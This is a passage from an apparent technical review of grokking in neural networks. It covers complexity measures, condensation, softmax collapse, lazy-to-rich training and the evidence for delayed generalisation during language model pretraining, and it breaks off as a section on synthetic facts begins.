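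The number of frequencies made little difference to the coefficients. At the largest prime, the networks used between four and seven circles, but their coefficients were all within about 10 per cent of one another. This may be because a few circles are enough to solve the task, which leaves the others partly redundant.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the coefficient at checkpoints during training, using only training data, and found that it closely followed the test loss. These estimates are less reliable because the theory applies to a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. The sampler therefore tends to drift towards weights with lower loss. They reduced this problem by allowing only moves at right angles to the gradient, but the results still depended heavily on the sampler's settings. A commenter objected that the curves did not clearly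 mark the start of generalisation, and that the falling training loss might explain the rise in the coefficient.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) later found a clearer pattern with many more runs. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, they trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points. Training accuracy was soon nearly perfect. The average coefficient then rose to a peak and declined, while training accuracy barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply. Falling training loss cannot easily explain this decline, which answers part of the commenter's objection.

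Cullen and colleagues compared the coefficient with the average curvature of the loss, a common measure of sharpness. The two moved together until the network had generalised. After that, the coefficient kept falling towards a plateau, but the curvature began to rise. The researchers interpret this as continued simplification, in which weight decay removes more constraints from the network while the loss becomes steeper in the directions that still matter. Judged by curvature, the network would therefore appear to be becoming more complex again.

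The formulas support the claim less well than the measurements do. For a network with *K* hidden units that memorises using only its output weights, the coefficient is at most *pK*/2. For a generalising network whose hidden units are all distinct, it is *K*(3*p* − 1)/2. With *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024, these come to about 27,100 and 80,900. By these figures, the generalising solution is more complex, and its coefficient is close to the maximum of about 81,400 for a network with 162,816 weights.

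The two formulas are not strictly comparable, since the first treats the input weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may contain fewer distinct units than the formula assumes, which would lower its coefficient. The coefficient would fall below 27,100 only if no more than about 340 of the 1,024 units were distinct. The evidence that grokking lowers the coefficient therefore comes from the experiments.

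Cullen and colleagues found that the final coefficient grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width generalised. If the rule alone determined the size of the solution, the extra units would be redundant and would not raise the coefficient. Panickssery and Vaintrob, by contrast, found only slightly higher values in networks more than three times as large. The two groups used different architectures and loss functions, and the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

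The coefficient also changes more gradually than the network's internal workings. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tracked the coefficient and the number of features in the hidden states of another network learning addition modulo 53. They counted the features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The number of features dropped sharply when the network generalised, around epoch 60, whereas the coefficient rose at first and then declined smoothly. The two measures had a correlation of 0.908, but any two quantities that fall during training will correlate strongly.

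*Less is More* (2025) reports similar evidence from the hidden states of networks learning modular addition, only some of which grokked. The local dimension of these states, roughly the number of directions in which neighbouring states vary, rose during the first few thousand steps, then dropped markedly in the runs that grokked. Like the feature count, local dimension describes how a network represents its inputs, so it is only indirect evidence of how much the parameters store.

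### Condensation

Neurons can also be redundant because they duplicate one another. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) use "condensation" to mean the tendency of neurons in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs. One way to detect it is to calculate the cosine of the angle between two neurons' incoming weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

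ReLU neurons that point in the same direction can be merged exactly. For example,

2 max(0, 3*x*) + 5 max(0, *x*) = 11 max(0, *x*),

so one neuron can do the work of two. A layer of 1,000 neurons that point in only ten directions is equivalent to a layer of ten, though it still has all its weights and may have a large norm. For neurons with smooth responses, the merger is only approximate. Xu and colleagues caution that merging neurons in a network that has not fully condensed can damage its performance.

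In condensation, complexity usually grows during training, the opposite of the simplification seen in grokking. When the initial weights are small, the neurons gather into a few directions early on. The number of directions then increases during training, and the effective rank rises with it in steps. Because the network starts simple and becomes more complex as it fits more of the data, it may never pass through a complicated memorising solution. This fits the finding in *Omnigrok* that small initial weights can remove the delay before generalisation.

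*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) describes a case closer to grokking, in which 200 ReLU neurons are trained with weight decay. At first the training loss drops quickly while the neurons point in many directions. The range of directions then begins to narrow. The test loss falls late, as in grokking. In the last stage, the angles within each group continue to shrink roughly exponentially, but the neurons' amplitudes have almost stopped changing. Measuring the parameter norm would therefore miss most of this final simplification.

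Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment that links condensation to rule learning in transformers. The network had to apply two functions in succession, drawn from a set of four simple ones, such as adding or subtracting a number. It trained on 14 of the 16 possible ordered pairs, which left out only the two that combined functions 3 and 4. With large initial weights, the network only memorised its training examples. With smaller ones, it could apply the 14 familiar pairs to new numbers, and with the smallest it also solved the two new pairs. The neurons became more condensed as the initial weights got smaller.

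Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, likewise found that the rule-based solutions were less complex than the memorised ones. They suggest that lower complexity allows the network to learn the rules. But they compared networks with different initial weights or weight decay, and these settings could affect condensation and rule learning separately. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) argues that the effect of weight decay on this kind of task depends on when in training it is applied, as well as on its strength.

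Counting directions can also miss a simple rule. In Gromov's formula for modular addition, many hidden units share a frequency but have different phases. Their weights therefore point in different directions, and no two can be merged, even though one short formula generates them all.

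## Where small weights, compression and generalisation come apart

Most of the networks described so far learned the rule under weight decay. Several groups have since produced grokking without it, and in most of their networks the parameter norm grew while test accuracy rose. Generalisation therefore does not require a falling norm. These networks may still be consistent with the broader claim that generalising knowledge is stored more compactly, because compactness can also be measured by the rank of the weights, which can fall while their norm grows.

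### Rounding errors that stop learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that many networks fail to generalise without regularisation because rounding errors stop their training. Their main example was an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained without weight decay on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 113.

The usual loss uses the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of them all. If the right answer's logit exceeds each of the 112 others by *s*, this sum divided by the right answer's own exponential is 1 + 112*e*^(−*s*). Computers often store such numbers to 24 binary digits, and at that precision the result rounds to exactly 1 once *s* reaches about 21. The loss is then exactly zero, and the right answer's logit no longer contributes to the gradient.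 Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. With 53 binary digits, it happens when *s* reaches about 41.

Networks reach such leads because enlarging their logits lowers the loss further. Once every training answer was right, the updates mostly scaled up the existing weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the direction that scales up the weights reached 0.9.

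Prieto and colleagues varied the precision of the softmax and found that test accuracy stopped improving just as the collapse began. Higher precision delayed the collapse, and smaller training sets made it start earlier, sometimes before test accuracy had improved at all. The researchers then replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, *x* + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − *x*) for negative ones. With this change, the MLP grokked on three standard tasks without regularisation, and its norm increased substantially.

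This growth in the weight norm is weaker evidence against the efficiency account than it looks. On that account, the more efficient circuit is the one that produces the same logits with a smaller norm. Here the logits keep growing, so the norm could rise even if the circuit that implements the rule is the more efficient one.

Prieto and colleagues checked for only one other sign of simplicity, by taking the Fourier transform of the output weights. A few frequencies dominated, as in the networks of Nanda and colleagues. Prieto and colleagues describe this check as superficial, but it suggests that the wave pattern can emerge without weight decay to remove the rest.

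When the part of each update that points along the current weights was removed, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps, with no memorising phase. Weight decay may therefore help mainly by limiting how much the weights grow along their current direction, rather than by favouring the smaller of two circuits.

### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explained grokking without referring to the size of the solution. A network can sometimes fit its training set while its parameters **w** stay close to their initial values **w**₀. Its output is then approximately

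*f*(**w**, **x**) ≈ *f*(**w**₀, **x**) + ∇*f*(**w**₀, **x**) · (**w** − **w**₀),

which is linear in the parameters. Such "lazy" training combines the features that the network happened to start with and learns no new ones. In "rich" training, the features themselves change. On this view, a network groks when it first fits the data lazily and learns better features later.

Their simplest example is a two-layer network that learns the function ½(**β** · **x**)², where **x** has *D* components and **β** is a fixed direction. The network's initial features suit linear functions much better than quadratic ones, so it fits the training examples partly with a linear function, which makes its predictions on unseen inputs worse. Later its weights turn towards **β**, and the test loss falls. Capturing the target would take about *D*² examples with the initial features but only about *D* with learned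 features, so grokking appears between these limits. In one set of runs, the network failed to generalise from 50 examples and grokked with 120. With 500, the training and test losses fell together.

Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no weight decay, and the weight norm rose during training. It also rose when a network with 100 hidden units grokked addition modulo 23. A squared-error loss penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, so ever-larger logits cannot explain this growth. In these two tasks, the solution that generalised had a larger norm than the one that first fitted the training data. This contradicts the efficiency account more directly than Prieto and colleagues' results do.

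Kumar and colleagues did not track effective rank, but their formula for the test error implies that it falls. Let *M* be the average of **w**ᵢ**w**ᵢᵀ over the hidden units, where **w**ᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit *i*. In a wide network, *M* starts close to the identity matrix, which has rank *D*. The error is zero only if *M* is proportional to **ββ**ᵀ, which has rank 1, so all the **w**ᵢ must lie along the same line. As the network approaches this solution, it becomes much simpler by rank while its norm increases.

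A constant α, which multiplies the network's output, controls how lazy the training is. A large α lengthened the delay and a small one removed it, on handwritten digits and in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. In that transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. But the transformer left the lazy regime early and still grokked, so Kumar and colleagues regard the lazy-to-rich transition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of grokking.

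### Penalties on sparsity and rank

The parameter norm is also a poor guide when training favours some other kind of simplicity. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained an MLP on 40 per cent of the sums modulo 97. They replaced weight decay with a penalty either on the weights' absolute values, which favours sparsity, or on the matrices' singular values, which favours low rank. Both penalties led to grokking, and weaker ones lengthened the delay before generalisation. With the sparsity penalty, the norm rose even as the network generalised. They also proved that, with either penalty, the length of the late phase of training is inversely proportional to the product of the penalty's strength and the step size.

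A small example shows why the choice of penalty matters. Suppose the true values of two unknowns are (0, 1), and the only measurement is *a*₁ + 2*a*₂ = 2. Among the pairs that fit, (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values. But (0.4, 0.8) has a smaller sum of squares, 0.8 instead of 1, so weight decay would lead to the wrong answer.

Notsawo and colleagues studied a larger version, with 100 unknowns, five of them nonzero, and 30 measurements. With a sparsity penalty, gradient descent quickly fitted the measurements and found the true values much later. With weight decay alone and large initial values, the test error changed abruptly late in training as the norm fell, but the network never found the true values. A sudden late change in test error and a shrinking norm are therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the rule.

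Other complexity measures did fall in these experiments, but training penalised them directly, so their fall is not independent evidence. The results also depend on the network. Nanda and colleagues never got their transformer to grok with a sparsity penalty. Prieto and colleagues suggest that this penalty shrinks large and small weights by the same amount, and may be too weak to stop large ones from growing until the softmax collapses.

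### Grokking in simpler models

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in models with no circuits. One was a linear regression with four weights and two training points. Only the first input mattered, and its weight started at 0.0005 while the other three started at 0.9. The model soon classified the training points correctly, but its accuracy on new points improved only later, as a penalty on squared weights took effect. Accuracy on new points did not always reach 100 per cent, and the delay required these unusual starting values.

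Miller and colleagues also saw grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between a new example and the training examples. In one task, a Gaussian process had to find the three relevant digits among forty. When the researchers removed the complexity penalty from either kind of model, grokking disappeared. This supports a general mechanism in which a model fits the data first and becomes simpler later. But these experiments cannot show that generalising models become compact without a penalty, because the researchers wrote one into the objective.

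### When test accuracy falls again

A network can generalise and then lose that ability with further training on the same data. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes an MLP whose test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and had collapsed by about ten million. To find a cause, the researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and looked for eigenvalues that still stood out, which they call correlation traps. Without weight decay, the first layer had no traps before grokking, one at the peak and an average of 7.5 after the collapse, with wide variation between runs.

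*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a similar decline in a network trained on modular addition. In the MLP, weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy, and some traps corresponded to individual training examples that the network had memorised. This fits the idea that stored cases build up again without weight decay. The exponent of a power law fitted to each layer's eigenvalues is close to 2 when test accuracy is highest. During the collapse, it fell below 2 in at least one layer of the MLP but rose above 2 in the modular addition network, so losing the rule doesn't always move the exponent in the same direction.

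### Why only some networks need regularisation

The table compares networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay or any other regularisation.

| Network | Task | Share of table used for training | Loss | Generalised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Power and colleagues | Division modulo 97 | 50% | Softmax | Yes, by about step 1,000,000 |
| Transformer of DeMoss and colleagues | Addition modulo 113 | 20% | Softmax | No |
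| MLP of Prieto and colleagues | Addition modulo 113 | 40% | Softmax | No |
| The same MLP | Addition modulo 113 | 40% | Modified softmax | Yes |
| MLP of Kumar and colleagues | Addition modulo 23 | 90% | Squared error | Yes |
| MLP of Mehendale and Chopra | Addition modulo 97 | 35% | Squared error | Yes, at about step 12,700 |

Numerical precision explains much of this pattern. A squared-error loss does not push logits towards infinity, so it avoids softmax collapse. A larger training set delays the collapse, which gives the network more time to learn the rule. DeMoss and colleagues trained on the smallest share of the table, so collapse is a likely reason for their networks' failures, although they did not test for it.

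Run length matters too. The transformer that Power and colleagues trained would have looked like a failure if they had stopped at step 100,000. Boursier and colleagues note that without weight decay, the move from lazy to rich training tends to happen much later and less sharply.

Initial scale has a more limited role. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) attributes grokking to initial weights that are too large relative to the target, and reports that reducing the ratio of weights to target removes the delay in generalisation. But Prieto and colleagues found that rescaling the output changed only when networks generalised, and that no scale made a network generalise if it did not do so by default.

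Some failures remain unexplained. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed without regularisation even with a squared-error loss, which rules out softmax collapse as the cause. The task may also matter. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026), all 24 runs with weight decay grokked and none of the 24 without it did, on tasks that included matching parentheses and translating commands into actions.

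### Does compression cause generalisation?

The fall in complexity has three possible interpretations. Compression might cause generalisation. Training pressure, such as weight decay, might cause both. Or the network might learn the rule first, and complexity might then fall as training removes what the rule has made unnecessary.

A network can grok without its weight norm falling, though the norm affects how long grokking takes. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, recorded the norm at which freely trained networks grokked. They then trained other networks, rescaling their weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. These networks grokked at every norm tested. The time they took grew roughly as *e*^(7.5ρ), so raising ρ by 0.1 about doubled it.

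Mehendale and Chopra tested the same idea for rank. They limited the rank of the matrix leading into their transformer's MLP block by writing it as a product of two smaller matrices. Factorising the matrix can itself change when the model generalises, so they compared each limit with a factorised matrix of full rank. With a limit of 32 directions, well above the roughly 13 that the solution needs, the average time to generalise stayed at about 14,000 steps. Tighter limits made grokking less reliable. With only five runs per setting and a spread of several thousand steps, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But in their MLP, a penalty that lowered the rank early delayed generalisation from step 12,700 to 16,200.

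The factorisation itself made their MLP grok seven to eight times sooner. Faster optimisation, rather than lower rank, may therefore explain why the modular addition network of Pearce and colleagues generalised only with a factorised matrix.

In the sparse recovery task of Notsawo and colleagues, infinitely many solutions fit the 30 measurements, and the sparsity penalty selects the true one. A pressure towards simplicity does cause generalisation here, but in modular addition training can find the rule without an explicit penalty of this kind.

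Some of the evidence also fits poorly with the idea that weight decay causes both compression and generalisation. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 hardly changed the time at which the network generalised, but effective rank later fell by only 0.5 per cent instead of 15 per cent. By this measure, more pressure towards small weights led to less compression. Without weight decay, the norm of the first layer grew by about 70 per cent between steps 20,000 and 100,000, while its effective rank fell from 115 to 99.

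In the transformer, the order of events favours cleanup. All 29 networks that grokked had memorised their training sets by step 250, but they reached 95 per cent test accuracy anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Their effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after they reached that accuracy, whether they got there early or late. The key frequencies could give the right answers well before that fall, as the restricted loss was halfway down nearly 2,000 steps before the networks reached 95 per cent test accuracy. Seven networks that memorised without generalising lost only 15 to 23 per cent of their effective rank, compared with 60 per cent in those that grokked. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which could explain part of that gap. The seventh had the same weight decay as the networks that grokked, and their rank was as high as its own until they generalised.

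*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) also found that the effective rank of the embedding kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after generalisation. In the MLPs, the rank at the transition was three to five times its final value. In a transformer without normalisation, 87 per cent of the fall in rank had happened by the transition. Adding normalisation reduced this to 25 per cent.

Cleanup can still contribute to the jump in test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra also counted how many directions each matrix needs to keep the network's outputs within 10 per cent of their original values. For most matrices, this number was halfway through its fall when test accuracy was about 60 per cent. Removing the memorising parts at that stage probably helped the rule raise test accuracy, even though it did not create the rule.

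Once a network has learned the rule, it may not need to stay compact. Xu switched off weight decay in a transformer that had already learned to track the depth of nested parentheses. Its weight norm grew to 40.4, compared with 15.3 when weight decay continued, but its test accuracy was only slightly lower, at 97.3 per cent rather than 98.2.

Cleanup is therefore the best supported of the three readings for modular addition. On this reading, the claim about storage can hold, but only if something removes the memorised answers, since a network could learn the rule and still keep them. After Mehendale and Chopra's MLP had generalised, its first layer still needed between 122 and 127 of its 128 directions to preserve the outputs, about as many as a network that had memorised random answers. They attribute this to the squared-error loss, which requires the network to reproduce every frequency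 in its targets. But many directions may still take few bits to describe, as with Gromov's formula.

Compressed file size would be a better test, but no published work appears to have measured it in a network that generalises while its norm grows. Researchers could do so by applying the method of DeMoss and colleagues to the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained without regularisation. If the files shrank as test accuracy rose, compactness would not depend on weight decay. If they stayed large, the smaller files measured so far might be due more to regularisation than to the rule the network learned.

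## Delayed generalisation in the training of language models

Networks that grok modular arithmetic train repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, often for thousands of passes. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, but they see most of that text about once. They hardly overfit, so there is no long period after overfitting in which a rule could replace stored examples.

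When a language model trains on each text only once, its test loss cannot fall long after its training loss, which is the delay that defines grokking. Each batch is new to the model until it trains on it, so the loss measured just before the update is in effect a test loss, and the two losses stay almost equal. Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining therefore have to redefine it, usually as the appearance of a skill well after the loss has levelled off.

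In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is not a practical concern in training frontier models. They point out that the effect weakens as datasets grow, that researchers had to greatly enlarge the initial weights to produce it on other kinds of data, and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed.

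Some developers repeat text because good text is running short. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), earlier work found that repetition brings sharply diminishing returns, more memorisation and overfitting. Weight decay helps with repeated text, as it does in arithmetic. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that removing weight decay badly worsened held-out loss in ordinary next-token models trained for 96 passes over a billion tokens. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), the usual weight decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting, and results kept improving as it rose to 0.5. These results show that weight decay can hold off overfitting, but they don't show models recovering from it late in training, though 96 passes are few compared with the number used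 in modular arithmetic experiments.

Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, can reverse the order seen in grokking, so that generalisation comes before memorisation. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* found that a model's accuracy on new problems closely follows the accuracy it had on the training problems before it memorised their solutions.

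### Copying from context

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, applied the looser definition to a single skill, copying. They trained a transformer with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of text. To test copying, they showed the model 50 sequences of random tokens, then repeated the beginning of one. The model had to continue with the six tokens that had followed it the first time. Knowledge of language does not help here, since random tokens have no natural continuation.

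The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at 15 billion. The timing depended on the number of updates, not the amount of text. Models trained on half or twice as much text per update also learned to copy after about 38,000 updates. Two forms of regularisation, dropout and weight decay, raised the final accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also brought the jump forward to 10 billion tokens.

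The model had never memorised answers to the copying test, although its curve looks like grokking. Lv and colleagues accept that the training loss cannot show when a model has fitted this task, because the training text is natural language and the test uses random tokens. They instead measured how well the model uses earlier context, with a score that settled after about 4,000 updates. The model kept getting better at copying random tokens long afterwards, so the skill probably spread from ordinary text to more unusual input.

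The parts responsible are induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They formed in shallow layers first and in deeper ones later. This circuit develops late, but there is no sign that it replaces a table of stored answers. Lv and colleagues did not measure whether the parameters became simpler.

### Expert pathways in OLMoE

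Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a much larger model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers have released checkpoints from its pretraining. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each input to only a few of them.

The researchers used ten evenly spaced checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. They covered mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. For each domain, they report taking 10,000 passages from the pretraining text and 10,000 test samples from a public benchmark. Because some test questions may have leaked into the training text, they removed the 10 per cent that the model seemed most likely to have seen.

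They counted a passage as memorised from a given checkpoint if it met two conditions there and at every later checkpoint:

1. its average loss per token was no higher than a threshold ε;
2. its loss was within 0.05 of its value at the end of training.

Li and colleagues chose ε separately for each domain, so that between 20 and 25 per cent of the passages qualified before the last checkpoint. Passages qualified at different times. Accuracy on each benchmark began to improve steadily only after a good number had qualified, and mathematics and code needed many more than the other two domains. They call this pattern local grokking.

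They then examined what kept changing inside the model after the loss on a passage had settled. In each layer, they ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them and kept the top ones until these made up 70 per cent of the total. The passage's pathway is the list of these experts, layer by layer. The edit distance between two pathways is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, turning 3, 1, 5 into 3, 2, 5 takes one substitution. Two passages with a small edit distance between their pathways use mostly the same experts.

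The average distance between passages' routes was low at first, when nearly all passages took the same route. It rose as the model learned to predict individual passages, then fell again after their loss had settled. It fell most steeply in the early layers but increased in the last layer. Distances between mathematical passages and code did not fall steadily, so the model was not just sending all passages along the same route. A second measure, which compares the experts chosen in successive layers for one passage, also showed routes becoming smoother over time.

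Both measures followed test accuracy closely across the four domains, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 for edit distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for the smoothness of the route. For training loss, the correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. Li and colleagues infer that the model keeps finding structure that related passages share, and so encodes them more efficiently. If they are right, something like the compression seen in grokking also occurs in a practical language model.

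### Weaknesses in the OLMoE evidence

The definition of "memorised" is weaker than the word suggests. Li and colleagues varied the loss threshold ε from 1.5 to 2.0 in the chemistry domain to check how much it mattered. At a loss of 1.5 per token, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 22 per cent, and at 2.0 about 14 per cent. A model that could recite the passage would give nearly every token a probability close to 1.

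The model had probably not yet been trained on many of these passages when they first counted as memorised. Step 5,000 is less than half a per cent of the way through training, so if each passage appeared only once and in random order, the model had seen about one in 220 of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low loss on text the model has not yet been trained on reflects what it learned from other text, and that earlier work might have counted this as generalisation.

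The most striking evidence of a delay comes from mathematics. The researchers grouped training passages by the step at which each passage qualified as memorised, and test questions by the step from which the model almost always answered them correctly. They then paired groups of passages with groups of questions that had similar content. *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), the published version of the work, gives the delay for four pairs.

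| Passages memorised from step | Share of training completed | Test questions stably correct from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 11% | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 22% | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 34% | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Each delay is just the difference between the two steps that define the groups. The jump in accuracy also follows from the grouping, since accuracy on questions that become stably correct at step 490,000 must be much higher after that step than before it.

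A model that learns nothing would show the same jump. Suppose it has a constant 50 per cent chance of answering each of 10,000 questions correctly at each of the ten checkpoints. About 78 questions will be wrong at the fourth checkpoint and right at all six later ones. Their average accuracy would be about 50 per cent at the first three checkpoints, zero at the fourth and 100 per cent from the fifth onwards. OLMoE did learn, but the sharpness of these curves is not evidence of how it learned. Focusing on passages memorised early also favours long delays, because it leaves more later checkpoints at which a matching group of questions can appear.

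Accuracy on whole benchmarks does not have this problem, and it did improve late in some domains. But those curves do not show when the model had fitted its training data. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), which analyses a much simpler model, cautions that delays in similar learning curves can have different causes. Mathematics and code may have improved late because they are harder than the other domains.

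The correlations rest on very few points, because Li and colleagues used only the checkpoints after accuracy in a domain had begun its steady rise. The rank correlations they report match what four checkpoints each would give in mathematics and chemistry, five in commonsense questions and six in code. Each domain has one tie, and the order is otherwise perfect except for edit distance in code, where two checkpoints are out of order. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily will be highly correlated. For instance, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares.

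Fine-tuning is a further complication. The raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly, so the researchers briefly trained each one on examples of instructions before testing it, using mathematical examples for the mathematics benchmark. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this makes it unclear whether the changes come from pretraining alone. They also criticise the reliance on training loss without a validation split, a comparable set of held-out examples. Such a set would also be a useful control for the pathways, because if the pathways of passages the model never trained on converged in the same way, the convergence would have little to do with how the model stores its training text.

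Li and colleagues partly answered the first objection with a much smaller mixture-of-experts model of 55 million parameters, which they tested without fine-tuning. After the loss on its passages had settled, the pathways for those passages again became more alike, and the measures again correlated strongly with accuracy. These correlations also appear to rest on about five checkpoints.

The theoretical argument relates simpler routing to a lower limit on error in a one-layer model, but it does not establish this relationship for OLMoE. It assumes that the router stays fixed and that the experts remain close to their initial weights. In OLMoE, however, the router weights adapted faster than the other parts, which conflicts with the first assumption. The second assumption describes the lazy training that Kumar and colleagues contrasted with feature learning.

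Even if the pathway results hold up, they are only indirect evidence about storage. A pathway shows which experts process a passage, not how many bits the model's parameters store. Two passages can pass through the same experts and still depend on details that those experts store separately.

### Grammar with and without exposure

Muckatira and colleagues made a substitute for the missing split between training and test sets. They used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. From each pair, the researchers extracted the phrases that contain the contrast, here "Paula references" and "Paula reference". They classed the pair as exposed if either phrase occurred word for word in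 the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The training text may well have contained other sentences that follow the same rule as an unexposed pair.

The experiment used models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, trained for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text. BLiMP has 67 sets of sentence pairs covering a range of grammatical phenomena. Six sets were suitable because accuracy on them started low enough and ended high enough to show a transition, and enough pairs were exposed.

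In five of the six sets, the exposed pairs reached 80 per cent accuracy before the unexposed ones. In the 60-million-parameter models, the unexposed pairs lagged by 100 to 900 steps, depending on the phenomenon and the run. To check whether the lag came from how the pairs happened to be grouped, the researchers made 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. In each of the five sets, a lag that long was rare among the random splits (p < 0.05) in at least two runs. The sixth set, one of two on determiner-noun agreement, showed no lag in any run.

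This design is better than the one for OLMoE because the models needed no fine-tuning and the researchers sorted the sentence pairs by what was in the training text rather than by when the model got them right. However, word frequency could also explain the result. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text tend to consist of common words, which a model learns early, so the models could get exposed pairs right first even if seeing the exact phrase made no difference. The random splits control for group size but not vocabulary, so the next step would be to compare exposed and unexposed pairs with equally common words.

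The measure of exposure also covers all 2,000 steps, so some phrases may have appeared in the training text only after the model had begun to judge them correctly, in which case it cannot have memorised them first.

The timing also differs from grokking. The training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000, so the models were still learning to predict ordinary text when the lag occurred. Muckatira and colleagues therefore call the lag an analogue of grokking.

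On most sets, the smallest model reached 80 per cent on the unexposed pairs earlier than the largest. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that its limited capacity may have forced it to find general patterns sooner. But the largest model was trained at half the learning rate, which could also explain why it was slower.

### Shorter codes and more dimensions

Muckatira and colleagues also measured the code length of the grammatical phrases in the unexposed pairs, which is the number of bits needed to encode a phrase using the model's predictions. The code length fell mostly during what they call the delayed-generalisation window and changed little afterwards.

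That window appears to run from step 100 to the step at which the unexposed pairs reach 80 per cent, typically between steps 600 and 1,100. Predictions for all text improve fastest in this period. Three quarters of the fall in training loss between steps 100 and 2,000 had occurred by step 600. The code length of these phrases should therefore fall substantially even if nothing special happens to grammar.

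Code length here also differs from the size of the model. In the minimum description length principle, it corresponds to *H*(*D*|*M*), the length of the data when encoded using the model, and not to *C*(*M*), the length of the model's description. A model can predict grammatical phrases better while its description gets longer.

The study's only measure of dimension showed a move away from compactness. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the hidden state at the end of the ungrammatical sentence from the one at the end of the grammatical sentence, and called the result a grammatical concept vector. In all five sets, these vectors had a higher effective rank after the model had generalised than at step 100, meaning that they were spread over more directions. By contrast, when a small network grokked modular addition, the number of features in its hidden states dropped sharply.

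One reason may be that low dimension early in training reflects how little the model has learned. A model that barely distinguishes one noun from another will produce much the same difference for every pair. As it learns more about individual words, the differences become more varied.

The calculation also leaves out what the vectors have in common, because the researchers subtracted their average before computing the rank. In most of the sets, this average direction became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences among the unexposed pairs. The model may have developed both a shared signal for the rule and more variation from one sentence to the next.

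None of this contradicts the claim about storage, which concerns parameters and not hidden states. But it means that a fall in the dimension of hidden states does not always indicate generalisation. Hidden states as a whole expand and contract in several phases during pretraining, which a later section describes.

Some of the internal changes were quite local. For determiner-noun agreement, the attention weight from the noun to its determiner rose by 0.81 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in one attention head, while in many other heads it changed little or fell.

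### Synthetic facts and two-step questions

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) kept the original definition of grokking but trained transformers on invented facts instead of sums, continuing far past overfitting. Such facts more closely resemble the knowledge in language models.

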